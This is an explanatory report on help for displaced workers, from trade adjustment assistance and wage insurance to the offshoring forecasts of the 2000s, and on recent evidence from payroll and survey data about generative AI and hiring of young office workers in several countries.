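Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with workers who lost them just before. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that the older one could get wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the economists subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose petitions had failed, since those workers could get disability benefits but not wage insurance.

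Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Eligible workers also found work about three months sooner, and their new jobs paid no less. One reason may be that wage offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work.

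Wage insurance helped displaced workers return to work sooner, but the effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year. It made no clear difference to whether they ever returned to work, changed industry or moved. Hyman and colleagues still estimate that it more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

These results come from workers around age 50, and the main estimates focus on layoffs where workers were likely to know about the program. The program was also very small. If millions of displaced workers had wage insurance, they would compete for the same openings, and each would probably gain less. Small programs in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, possibly because their rules made it hard to take part.

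We can't use the $50,000 and $18,000 figures to rank the two kinds of help. The first compares approved workers with rejected ones over ten years. The second compares two approved groups over four years, and the younger group could still get training. A smaller study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, suggests that both kinds of help may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better value, at least for older workers, since it costs far less per person.

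### Helping people or helping places

Trade Adjustment Assistance could do little for most of the people who ended up without factory jobs in trade-exposed towns, because they were under 18 in 2000 and had not lost factory jobs themselves.

Aid to places, such as grants to a local college or subsidies for employers who open there, could reach these young people and the cook at the diner too. But it might not reach the laid-off furniture workers, because people like them got few of the new jobs when employment in exposed towns recovered.

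Helping displaced workers can also hurt their towns. Hyman found that in counties with high unemployment, approval for assistance made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to take a job in another commuting zone. That is probably good for the workers, but the town loses residents and customers.

Tariffs are also meant to help places by protecting the industries they already have, but the tariffs imposed in 2018 and 2019 don't seem to have restored jobs. Autor and other economists compared areas by how much the new tariffs protected local industries and found no measurable gain in employment. Retaliatory tariffs from China and other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal payments to farmers offset only part of the harm. Tariffs also make imported steel and parts more expensive for American factories. A tariff on China is unlikely to bring back a furniture plant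 that closed in 2004, especially if stores can buy furniture from Vietnam.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

In the year to mid-March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. They dealt mainly with collecting data and supporting training. Later proposals have been more ambitious. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the whole collection "a soup, not a plan."

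The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025, is the closest proposal to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). It would give the Labor Department $1 million to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program," drawing on the lessons of TAA, but it wouldn't create the program. Representative Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, includes a similar study.

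Other bills would pay for help directly:

- Senator Durbin's bill would add $40 million a year in grants for displaced workers, according to congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow’s Workforce Act of 2026*. At TAA's cost per person, that would cover about 1,500 people.
- Senator Warner's bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would create a national board to support training.
- Representative Casar's bill would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The money would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as described by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
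- Senator Kelly's bill would create a trust fund for workers and have the companies that benefit most from AI pay for it, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
- Senator Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent and would cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

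None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The PREPARE Act had made no progress by May, according to congress.wiki's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* page, and Wyden introduced his bill only on October 23. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

### Proving that AI was the cause

In a trade case, an investigator could ask a furniture plant's customers whether they had switched to a Chinese supplier. Even with such evidence, the decisions were difficult, and investigators often disagreed about similar cases. Hyman's study was possible only because of these disagreements, and he warns that automation may have partly caused some of the borderline layoffs.

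An AI case could be much harder. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 claims clerks, and 20 leave every year. It normally replaces them all, but this year it starts using AI and hires only five. It now has 15 fewer clerks and has laid off nobody. To blame AI for the 15 missing jobs, an investigator would need to know how many clerks the company would have hired without it. The company may also have lost customers, sent some work to India or hired too many people two years earlier. Even if the investigator could prove that AI was the cause, nobody would know which 15 applicants would have been hired. If AI mostly reduces entry-level hiring, this would be a serious problem for any program modeled on TAA.

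The PREPARE Act would make employers report when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate its share of the job losses. The insurance company wouldn't have to report anything, since it had no layoff. Employers that did report would have to estimate how many jobs they would have cut without AI. The bill requires only a good-faith estimate, and employers might exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or play it down to avoid bad publicity.

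The legal standard would also affect who gets help. Under the 1974 trade law, imports had to have "contributed importantly" to a layoff. In 1981 Congress voted for a stricter test, requiring imports to be at least as important as any other cause, according to a Cato Institute history. If the same tests were applied to AI, workers whose layoff was 40 percent due to AI and 60 percent due to weak sales could qualify under the first test but not the second.

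The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed relying partly on an official list of occupations affected by automation. This would be faster than investigating each employer. But people in listed occupations also lose jobs for ordinary reasons, and the list could easily go out of date because AI is improving so quickly. At a Senate panel in July, one expert suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file (Senator Banks, 2026). The records would then show which occupations were shrinking, but not why.

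The simplest solution is to help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason," and Wyden's bill takes a similar approach. A program like this would cost more per year than a narrow one because many more people would qualify, but it would avoid the delays and arbitrary decisions that come with proving the cause of each job loss.

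General programs can still fail to help workers hit by a concentrated shock. The national unemployment rate never rose above 6.3 percent between 2000 and 2007, so a national trigger of 8.5 percent would have given furniture workers no extra weeks of benefits during the steepest part of the China shock. Wage insurance for all displaced workers wouldn't need a trigger, because it depends only on a person's old and new pay. But like ordinary unemployment benefits, it requires a previous job, so it would not help a graduate whom the insurance company never hired.

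## The forecast that office jobs would follow factory jobs abroad

Economists already debated in the mid-2000s whether office workers would suffer as factory workers had, that time from competition from educated workers in India and other low-wage countries, who could now work for American companies over the internet. In the late 1990s, US companies short of programmers had hired Indian firms to prepare their computers for the year 2000 and liked the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*. After the 2001 recession, companies sent more kinds of office work abroad, such as processing credit card receipts and preparing financial analyses.

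The most influential warning came from Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. His *Foreign Affairs* article *Offshoring* (2006) argued that moving service work abroad could become a new industrial revolution. Other economists replied that buying services from abroad was ordinary trade. Blinder (2007) accepted that it might be nothing new in theory, but he expected it to grow so large that many Americans would have to change how they earned their living.

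### Which jobs could move

Blinder thought a job's risk of moving abroad depended mainly on whether a worker could deliver the service electronically, over a long distance, without much loss of quality. He thought this mattered more than education, although many people assumed that jobs requiring little of it were the most at risk. A taxi driver and a surgeon have to be where the customer is, but a call center operator and a statistician don't. Work that isn't routine could also move abroad, for example if a drug company employed a research scientist in Bangalore.

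Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, sorted 817 occupations using a government-sponsored database of what people do at work. He asked up to three questions about each one:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If so, the job can't move.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit? If not, the job is highly offshorable.
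3. If so, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? If not, the job is offshorable, and otherwise it is hard to offshore.

He then gave each occupation that could conceivably move a score within its category.

| Category | Score | Examples | Jobs in 2004 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | Computer programmers (100), actuaries (96), bookkeeping clerks (84) | 8.2 |
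| Offshorable | 51–75 | Accountants (72), machinists (61) | 20.7 |
| Hard to offshore | 26–50 | Travel agents (50), sales managers (26) | 8.8 |
| Not offshorable | 0–25 | Doctors, taxi drivers, child care workers | 92.6 |

The database rates the importance of various activities in each job from 0 to 100. Working directly with the public rates 28 for financial analysts and 74 for sales managers, which is one reason Blinder gave financial analysts a score of 76 and sales managers 26. The scores are a ranking, so a score of 100 doesn't mean a job is certain to move.

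The first two categories contain 28.9 million jobs, or 22 percent of the total in 2004. Adding the third gives 37.8 million, or 29 percent. Blinder thought this many jobs could become offshorable within a decade or two. He expected only a fraction of them to move, but did not predict how many.

These totals also include factory work. Production occupations on Blinder's list account for about 9 million of the 28.9 million jobs, and many of the other 20 million or so are in offices.

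The scores had almost no correlation with education (0.08) or wages (0.01). However, the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations already earned about 14 percent less than expected for their education. Blinder thought the possibility of foreign competition might be holding down their pay, even though few service jobs had moved abroad yet.

Blinder based the scores on his own judgment because mechanical methods gave strange results. One earlier method, based on whether an occupation was concentrated in certain parts of the country, rated lawyers and judges as 96 percent tradable and data entry workers as only 7 percent. When 901 Harvard business students scored the occupations in teams, their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's, and they put the share of offshorable jobs at 21 to 42 percent. This suggests that people broadly agreed about which jobs could move, but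 it doesn't show whether employers would move them.

### Objections at the time

In ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), Robert Atkinson argued that Blinder had exaggerated the number of jobs likely to move, probably by a factor of ten. He thought Blinder had counted too many jobs as tradable, overestimated how many of those would leave, and ignored the jobs that service exports would create.

The second criticism is partly a misreading of Blinder, who was counting jobs that could move. But Atkinson was right that the number likely to move mattered more to workers. In 2007 he and Howard Wial projected that 2.2 percent of jobs in 246 metropolitan areas would move abroad between 2004 and 2015. The consulting firm Forrester had forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would leave between 2003 and 2015, or about 300,000 a year.

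Other researchers got lower numbers partly because they used narrower definitions. Bardhan and Kroll estimated that 11 percent of US jobs were vulnerable, but they included only occupations in which companies had already sent some work abroad or planned to. Blinder thought this was too narrow because service offshoring had barely begun.

The objection about exports was strong. VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable* points out that the United States sold more computing and business services abroad than it bought between 1980 and 2003. Services vary much more than basic factory goods, so a country can import one kind of legal or engineering work while exporting another, and cheaper communication can increase both. *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (Liu and Trefler, 2017) reports that by 2016, US service exports were much larger than goods exports when measured by value added.

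### What had happened ten years later

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations over roughly the following decade and found no relationship. Occupations that had seemed easy to move abroad grew about as fast as the others.

A *New York Times* article by Ben Casselman, quoted in *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, gives a simpler count. Of the 26 highly offshorable occupations for which Ozimek had data, 15, including actuaries, gained jobs and 11, including data entry workers, lost them. Together, the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs over ten years. The second category gained more than 1.5 million jobs, even though it includes most factory occupations.

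Blinder had noticed that the government's job growth projections for 2004 to 2014 were also unrelated to his scores. He saw this as a reason to be cautious about the projections, since offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the government expected. Ozimek's results suggest that the government was right not to expect much difference in growth between offshorable occupations and others.

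Blinder's scores did predict where working from home would grow. The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the decade to 2017 it rose most in the occupations he had scored highest. He had correctly identified jobs that people could do from a distance, but many of the people who did them remotely were in the United States.

Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, an online freelance marketplace with an interest in showing that remote work was good for Americans. His main comparison uses public Census Bureau data and published scores, so other economists can check it. His evidence from Upwork is weaker. He reports that American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, but most of the freelancers they hired could still have been abroad.

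The Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 160 service occupations, with 30 million jobs, that companies might be able to move abroad. Between 2001 and 2007, employment in these occupations grew slightly faster than in services as a whole. But in the 33 most vulnerable occupations, including programmers and bookkeeping clerks, employment and wages grew more slowly than average. A comparison across hundreds of occupations could easily miss an effect limited to a few of them.

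### Workers who were harmed

An occupation, like a town, can gain jobs while some of the people in it lose theirs. Liu and Trefler looked for this kind of harm between 1996 and 2007. They used government surveys of the services American companies bought abroad, matched each service to the occupations that provide it, and followed individual workers from one March to the next. Over ten years, rising service imports from China and India had these effects on exposed workers:

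- The number moving to a lower-paying occupation rose by 16 percent.
- The share becoming unemployed rose by almost a percentage point, which could have raised white-collar unemployment from 3.0 to 3.9 percent.
- Average earnings fell by 2.3 percent.

The losses were much larger for workers who had to change jobs. Earnings fell by 15 percent among those who moved to a lower-paying occupation and by 43 percent among those who became unemployed. Service exports had no statistically significant effect on earnings, unemployment or moves between occupations, so there is little sign that exports offset the harm to these workers.

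The earnings estimates are less secure than the others. In an earlier version of the study, Liu and Trefler (2011) found that changing occupation had no significant effect on earnings if they assumed that workers choose occupations that suit their abilities. Their first paper on the subject, *Much Ado About Nothing* (2008), had found only very small effects of any kind, and they say the later study replaces it.

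Liu and Trefler's results are compatible with Ozimek's, because they studied an earlier period and followed workers, while he counted jobs. Together, they suggest that service offshoring harmed some office workters without causing a general decline in the jobs that seemed most exposed.

### Why most of the jobs stayed

Blinder asked whether a job could move. An employer also has to ask whether moving it would save money. Liu and Trefler use a model in which a company sends a task abroad if:

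foreign wage × foreign hours × cost of distance < US wage × US hours

The cost of distance is a multiplier that covers the extra expense of doing work far away, such as explaining it, checking it and correcting mistakes. Suppose a financial report takes an American analyst 10 hours at $40 an hour, or $400. An analyst in India takes 12 hours at $10 an hour, or $120. If distance doubles the cost, the Indian report comes to $240, and the company saves $160. If distance quadruples the cost, the report comes to $480, and the work stays in the United States. The report also comes to $480 if distance only doubles the cost but the Indian analyst's pay rises to $20 an hour.

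Some companies found working at a distance harder than they had expected. Dell brought some of its customer support back to the United States after complaints. Other companies had to hire American technicians to fix software written abroad. According to a 2006 *BusinessWeek* article cited by the Congressional Research Service, companies had sent abroad perhaps a tenth of the computing and business work they could have, partly because managers were still learning how to use foreign staff. Pay was also rising in India, although companies could turn to other low-wage countries.

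Ozimek argues that quality matters more in office work than in manufacturing. A store can compare two similar chairs by price, but a company choosing an analyst also cares about judgment, language and knowledge of its business. This is plausible, though it applies more to actuaries than to data entry clerks.

Demand can also grow faster than the amount of work that leaves. In the same model:

US workers = workers per unit of work × (total work − work done abroad)

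Suppose 100 American analysts produce 1,000 reports a year. Demand rises to 1,400 reports, and companies move production of 300 of them to India. The remaining 1,100 reports require 110 American analysts. Without offshoring, employment might have risen to 140, although some of the new demand may exist only because reports have become cheaper. A count of American analysts would show the ten added jobs but not the 30 that went to India.

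Jobs can also change without disappearing. A company might send routine coding abroad and have its American programmers spend more time talking to customers and checking the code that comes back. If it then calls them software engineers, the number of programmers in the statistics will fall even though nobody has been laid off. Work also varies within an occupation. Blinder divided customer service representatives equally among his four categories because some work entirely by phone while others travel to meet customers.

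It is unclear how much each of these explanations contributed. The government had no complete count of jobs lost to offshoring. Its survey of large layoffs missed small companies and detected factory losses better than office losses.

### Lessons for other exposure scores

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, cites the offshoring forecast in a 2026 study as a reason for humility in predicting which jobs AI will affect. Many AI exposure scores have a weakness similar to Blinder's, because they rate what the technology could do in each occupation. Turning such a score into a number of lost jobs requires at least three more estimates: how much of the work employers will hand over to AI, how demand will change, and what the workers will do instead.

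Autor and colleagues measured exposure to Chinese imports by how much imports had actually grown in each industry, so they knew that American customers were buying the goods. Blinder had to guess which services American companies might one day buy abroad. Liu and Trefler's work is the closest equivalent to the China studies because it measured actual service imports, and it found harm.

Ozimek's results show only that one kind of exposure did not lead to widespread job losses over about ten years, so they don't establish that exposed office workers are safe from any new technology. The jobs may have stayed largely because working with people far away was expensive and awkward, and a different technology could face very different obstacles. For example, a task that is hard to explain to a team in another time zone might be easy to give to software, or the reverse.

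Ten years may also be too short a test. Blinder was looking a decade or two ahead, and companies can take a long time to reorganize. Someone who predicted in 1990 that Chinese competition would eliminate many American factory jobs would have seemed wrong in 2000, when factories employed nearly as many people as before.

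## Generative AI and office employment since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have scored occupations for their exposure to generative AI, much as Blinder scored them for offshoring. This time they can check the scores against payroll records only a few months old. By mid-2026 those records showed no general loss of US office jobs, but they did show fewer people in their early twenties working in the most exposed occupations, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. It is unclear how much of this decline AI caused, and studies from other countries give mixed results.

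### How economists measure exposure to AI

The main American study uses scores from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), who took each occupation's tasks from the same government-sponsored database that Blinder used. For each task, they asked whether a language model could halve the time needed without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this on its own, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its tasks' scores.

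The table applies this method to a bookkeeping clerk, with invented ratings.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write to customers about unpaid bills | Yes, on its own | 1 |
| Summarize the month's spending for a manager | Yes, on its own | 1 |
| Match payments to invoices | Yes, with software that connects it to the accounts | 0.5 |
| Prepare the payroll | Yes, with software that connects it to the accounts | 0.5 |
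| Take cash to the bank | No | 0 |

(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6

If the five tasks take equal time and AI halves the time needed for four of them, the clerk saves 40 percent of the working week. The employer could then cut staff, take on more customers, or have the clerk check the accounts more carefully, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI will eliminate 60 percent of bookkeeping jobs.

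The scores also go out of date quickly. Eloundou and colleagues made them when GPT-4 was new, and much of the extra software that was hypothetical then now exists. AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a set of software engineering tests in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024.

Another approach is to look at what people use AI for. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its model Claude to the tasks in each occupation. It also separates conversations in which the user hands over a task (automation) from those in which the user gets help with it. Suppose 1,000 conversations are about bookkeeping. In 600, users ask Claude to write a letter or sort payments, in 300 they ask it to explain a rule or comment on a draft, and 100 are unclear. Bookkeeping then has an automation share of 60 percent.

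These records are better evidence of how people use AI than ratings of what it could do, but they leave out other companies' models. They also don't identify the users, so they can't show whether Claude is doing work that an employee used to do. For example, a shop owner who has Claude do the books may never have employed a bookkeeper.

### What US payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for companies that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

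The study found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate from this that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 young workers, divided between the two groups as they were in the sample.

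| | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in November 2022 | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |
| Change | −11% | +10% | −2% |
| Workers in June 2026 | 507 | 473 | 980 |
| Workers if employment had grown by 10% | 627 | 473 | 1,100 |

507 ÷ 627 = 0.81, or 19 percent below

Only about half of the shortfall of 120 workers is a fall in employment. The rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed. The 19 percent is a relative effect, so it would also grow if young people chose less exposed occupations. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, but still has a job. Some young people may have made this kind of switch, but it can't explain the whole effect, because total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2 percent while it grew in every older age group.

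Older workers in the exposed occupations show no similar gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. If demand for the work had collapsed, employment of experienced staff would probably have fallen too.

The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. An earlier version of the study reported 13 percent for July 2025, but that figure came from a different calculation that adjusts for changes at each company, so comparing it with the 19 percent would overstate the gap's growth.

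### Fewer hires, with little change in pay

Employment can fall without any layoffs, as with the insurance company's claims clerks. Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Every year 25 of them leave or turn 26, and the firm normally replaces them all. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it will have 85 young workers after three years.

The ADP records fit this pattern. The share of young workers leaving their employers has fallen since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Layoffs caused by AI should have had the opposite effect. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022.

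Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California unemployment claims by Hyman, von Wachter and others, which found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. When all employers hire less, a 22-year-old looking for a first office job is hurt more than one who has worked in a warehouse since 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. This answers the objection fairly well, although their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is smaller and its employment figures fluctuate more.

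Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, and starting pay for young people had no clear relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to change salaries, so the effect could come later. The records also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the pay in many of the most exposed jobs.

### Whether the gap follows the use of AI

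The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from Claude usage records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by the share of Claude use that automated tasks, by how often people used Claude for help, and by total use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation share. The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40.

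Using Claude for help had no measurable effect on young workers' employment. Among people aged 41 to 49, a one standard deviation increase in this use was associated with about 2 points more employment growth. Later releases of the Claude data give similar results.

The age difference may arise because AI is good at using written knowledge, such as accounting rules or programming manuals. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while an accountant with 20 years' experience also knows which clients tend to hide problems. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that depend on formally taught knowledge, but that relationship is no longer significant after accounting for how many workers have degrees.

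Young people have been harmed most in the occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude. High interest rates wouldn't obviously cause this pattern, so it is harder to explain without AI. But it doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because some of those tasks may also be easy to send abroad.

### Other explanations

Several other things happened at about the same time. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work may have made it harder to train new staff, and school closures may have left some graduates less prepared.

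Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. The longer sample follows companies from 2018 and the shorter one from 2021.

| What the comparison accounts for | Companies followed since 2018 | Companies followed since 2021 |
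|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote and hybrid job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates changes the results little, although the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations also changes little. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, find a much larger role for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that study's method as closely as they could with the ADP records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the datasets.

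Accounting for education reduces the estimate far more, by half in the longer sample and by about 70 percent in the shorter one. None of the four estimates that account for education is significant at the 5 percent level.

It isn't clear whether economists should adjust for education. If generative AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes much of AI's effect from the estimates. But if employers want fewer graduates for some other reason, such as the pandemic's effect on their schooling, the larger estimates, made without the adjustment, overstate AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the results with and without the adjustment as a range.

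The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate because few useful comparisons exist. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed occupations largely means comparing office work with manual work. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education as the full explanation. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment declined overall and exposure made less difference.

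Comparisons within the same company should remove the effects of events such as a technology firm's hiring freeze. These comparisons also suggest lower employment among young workers exposed to AI, but the estimates are more precise in some samples than in others, and they changed more than the main results when the economists improved their data.

### Trends before ChatGPT

Employment in occupations exposed to AI had already diverged from employment in other occupations before 2022. During the early pandemic, people could do most office jobs from home, while restaurants and shops closed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points.

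The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which they had done by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward and took the exposed occupations well below their position in 2018 and 2019. Because the decline continued for more than three years after late 2022, the end of the boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The timing therefore fits AI better than it fits a return to normal. However, few employers had reorganized their work around ChatGPT by early 2023, so AI is unlikely to explain a decline that continued without pause from 2022 into 2023. Frank and others, in a 2026 study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. Autor and colleagues faced a similar question about the China shock, but the zones exposed to it had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1980s.

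In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write, "These are descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI."

### Weaker results in government data

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The study has survey data only through 2024, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the ADP gap over the same two years. The table shows the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations, in percentage points.

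| Sector | ADP | Census Bureau survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The survey's overall gap could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1. Changes in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration explain part of the disagreement, but using the raw number of respondents only moves the overall gap from −2 to about −5.

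The two sources show similar declines at banks, consultancies, software companies and similar employers, so the decline there is probably real. Their results differ for schools, hospitals and government offices. Young people who would once have joined a consulting firm may have found office jobs in a hospital instead. ADP's sample also overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations, and it could miss graduates who went to small or new businesses. Applying the 19 percent to all young Americans in exposed jobs would therefore be a mistake.

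The monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate includes too few young people in each occupation to be much help. Government records from employers cover more people, but they list each worker's industry and not the occupation, so an accountant at a furniture plant counts as a furniture worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, who used such records and found a similar pattern by age and industry, with fewer young people entering industries exposed to AI. Tucker also found that interest rates played only a limited role.

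### Denmark

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined large surveys on the use of AI chatbots with government records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

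Jobs changed as employers gave people new tasks, such as checking AI-written text or fitting AI into existing systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots also moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

A 2 percent limit on job losses across a whole workplace is consistent with a large fall in the number of young staff. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If a company with 100 employees has ten people of that age and their number falls by 19 percent, it loses about two of them, or 2 percent of its staff.

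*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the Danish study, found no effect in early-career jobs either, which is harder to reconcile with the American payroll data. The Danish results stop two years after ChatGPT's release, but the ADP gap was already large by 2024, so timing explains only part of the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard relied on differences in who had adopted chatbots, which can understate the harm AI does to employment. If one accounting firm uses AI and hires fewer graduates, while another holds off hiring because it expects to use AI next year, the two would look alike even though AI had affected both. A firm may also adopt AI because business is going well, which would hide any harm to its employment.

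### France and Canada

French evidence looks more like the American results. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at companies that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

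Press coverage of the study gives larger-sounding numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

Neither figure is a count of lost jobs. At the accounting firm with 100 young workers, a 28 percent fall in hiring would mean taking on 18 people a year instead of 25. If the number leaving also fell to 18, the firm would still have 100 young workers, though seven fewer people would get jobs there each year. The 28 percent therefore can't be compared with the 19 percent in the American study, which measures how many people have jobs.

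Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

The effects may be clearest in programming. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States, mostly among young people entering the field, while the industry's value added has kept rising. Weak demand alone doesn't easily explain a fall in jobs when output is growing. AI is a natural explanation, though sending routine coding abroad could have a similar effect.

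Two public institutions in Canada have reached rather different results. At Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They warn that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and that the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States could have affected the more recent ones.

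A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

The Bank of Canada compared how easily people found work in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, before the pandemic and in 2025.

| Difference between the most and least exposed occupations (percentage points) | 2015–2019 | 2025 |
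|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a job | −2.2 | −13.9 |
| Rate of losing or leaving a job | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The change is large, and again it comes from hiring. But the comparison leaves out the years from 2020 to 2024, so the gap could have opened before employers used much AI. The Logic reports that the bank's researchers call the results early signals and don't claim that AI alone caused them.

These Canadian findings are compatible because, if people in exposed occupations rarely lose their jobs, employment can keep growing even as those jobs become much harder to get. The American and French data also show less hiring and few extra departures. This pattern would be expected if employers were using AI to avoid filling vacancies, but also if they were simply cautious about the economy. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that the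 overall effect on employment is still uncertain.

### Why the evidence is weaker than for Chinese imports

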